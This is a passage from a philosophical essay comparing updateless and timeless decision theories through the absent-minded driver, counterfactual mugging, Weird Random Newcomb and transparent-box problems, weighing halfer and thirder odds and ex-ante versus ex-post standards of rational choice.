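UDT1.1 and the updateless forms of CDT and EDT answer the driver's problem without assigning a probability to his being at the first exit, so they avoid the dispute between halfers and thirders. One defender of this approach argues that "I am at the first exit and not the second" isn't a proper event, because on some trips the driver is at both. On this view, the only proper event is that he is at one exit or the other during the trip, which he already knew would happen.

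But the driver can wonder which exit he is at, and a policy-level theory can tell him which bets on that question to take. Suppose that at every exit a passenger offers a bet that wins $2 if this is the first exit and loses $3 if it is the second. If the driver drives on with probability 2/3 and always accepts, he wins $2 on every trip and loses $3 on two-thirds of them, so he breaks even on average, and the bet has a thirder's odds. Now suppose that the passenger settles only one of the trip's bets, chosen at random. The fair bet then has a halfer's odds, winning $1 at the first exit and losing $2 at the second.

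The driver can therefore bet sensibly without deciding whether halfing or thirding is correct. This is an advantage if probabilities exist to guide choices. But anyone who thinks that a driver looking at an exit sign should have some degree of confidence about where he is will find the account incomplete, because the fair odds depend on how the passenger settles the bets, while the driver's evidence about his location stays the same.

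### Weights the agent no longer believes

The difficulty in the mugging is that the agent gives heads a weight of one half while knowing that the coin landed tails. One way to make sense of this is to read a world's weight in UDT as a measure of how much the agent cares about what happens there, rather than as a belief. On this reading, all possible worlds are equally real, and learning that it is in a tails world doesn't give the agent a reason to care less about the heads worlds.

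This makes UDT consistent, but it doesn't give someone who cares only about the actual world a reason to pay. It also makes the choice of prior harder to criticise. We can criticise a belief for not fitting the evidence, but it is less clear what would make it a mistake to care about one possible world more than another.

Slepnev's argument about writing a program suggests another defence, that the weights belong to the agent's designer. But the policy a designer would pick isn't always the one that seems best from the program's position. In the *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, Omega chooses a program at random and fills the opaque box if that program takes one box when given its own number twice as input. Your program then receives two numbers, the random program's and its own. If they match, Omega has already run your program on this input, so the usual reason to take one box seems to apply.

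You still do better to write a program that always takes both boxes. One alternative is a program that takes one box when the numbers match and both otherwise. If Omega happens to choose that alternative, the box is full whichever of the two you wrote, and the program that always takes both earns an extra $1,000. Otherwise the two earn the same. Your choice of program doesn't change Omega's random program, but a program that evaluates a different output assumes that output everywhere its code runs. So an argument about what a designer would want doesn't automatically support choosing as if you controlled every instance of your own calculation.

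### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories by how much an agent would earn on average if it faced a problem repeatedly. Their opponents reply that Newcomb's problem just rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can be unfair in this way. For example, a predictor could reward only those who always choose the alphabetically first option, and this wouldn't make choosing alphabetically wise. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor responds to which boxes the agent will take, not how it decides, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

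TDT's claim to win holds only for problems that are fair in this sense. A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a prisoner's dilemma in which you submit a program to play against a TDT program. Mutual cooperation pays each side 5 and mutual defection pays each side 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other side gets 0. The TDT program assigns equal probability to facing another TDT program or a CDT program. Its expected payoff is 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. You then get 6 by submitting a CDT program and only 5 by submitting a TDT program. Yudkowsky could reply that the case falls outside the class of problems he had in mind, because the other program's behaviour depends on how yours makes its decision.

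Even in a fair problem, which theory does best depends on when we calculate the expected payoff. If we judge the mugging by the probabilities before the toss, no theory can beat one that selects the policy with the highest expected payoff by those probabilities, because that is the quantity we are measuring. For the same reason, if we judge it by the agent's probabilities after tails, no theory can beat one that maximises expected payoff by them.

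The two standards differ widely in the transparent boxes case. Before the prediction, a policy of leaving the $1,000 behind on seeing the million is worth $979,010 more than always taking both boxes. Once the agent sees the million, taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more. Schwarz objects to FDT on this ground, because it requires the agent to ignore the million it can see and consider what the box would contain if the theory recommended something else. A defender can answer that agents who reason like Schwarz rarely see a full box. This is true, and it gives anyone who has yet to face the predictor a good reason to want the policy of leaving the $1,000, but an agent who already sees the full box gains no money by following it.

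The driver has a stronger reason than Nesov's agent to accept the earlier standard. If he makes the trip many times and follows that standard, he himself receives an average of 4/3 per trip, while a policy that looks better at each exit leaves him with less money. Nesov's agent plays only once and has already lost the toss.

Armstrong makes a more modest claim for his anthropic decision theory, which applies a similar policy-level approach to problems like Sleeping Beauty. He says that following it brings certain gains, but not that it is the ideal theory of rational choice. Someone who claims that paying Omega is ideally rational needs a reason to count gains by the earlier probabilities, and the size of those gains isn't such a reason.
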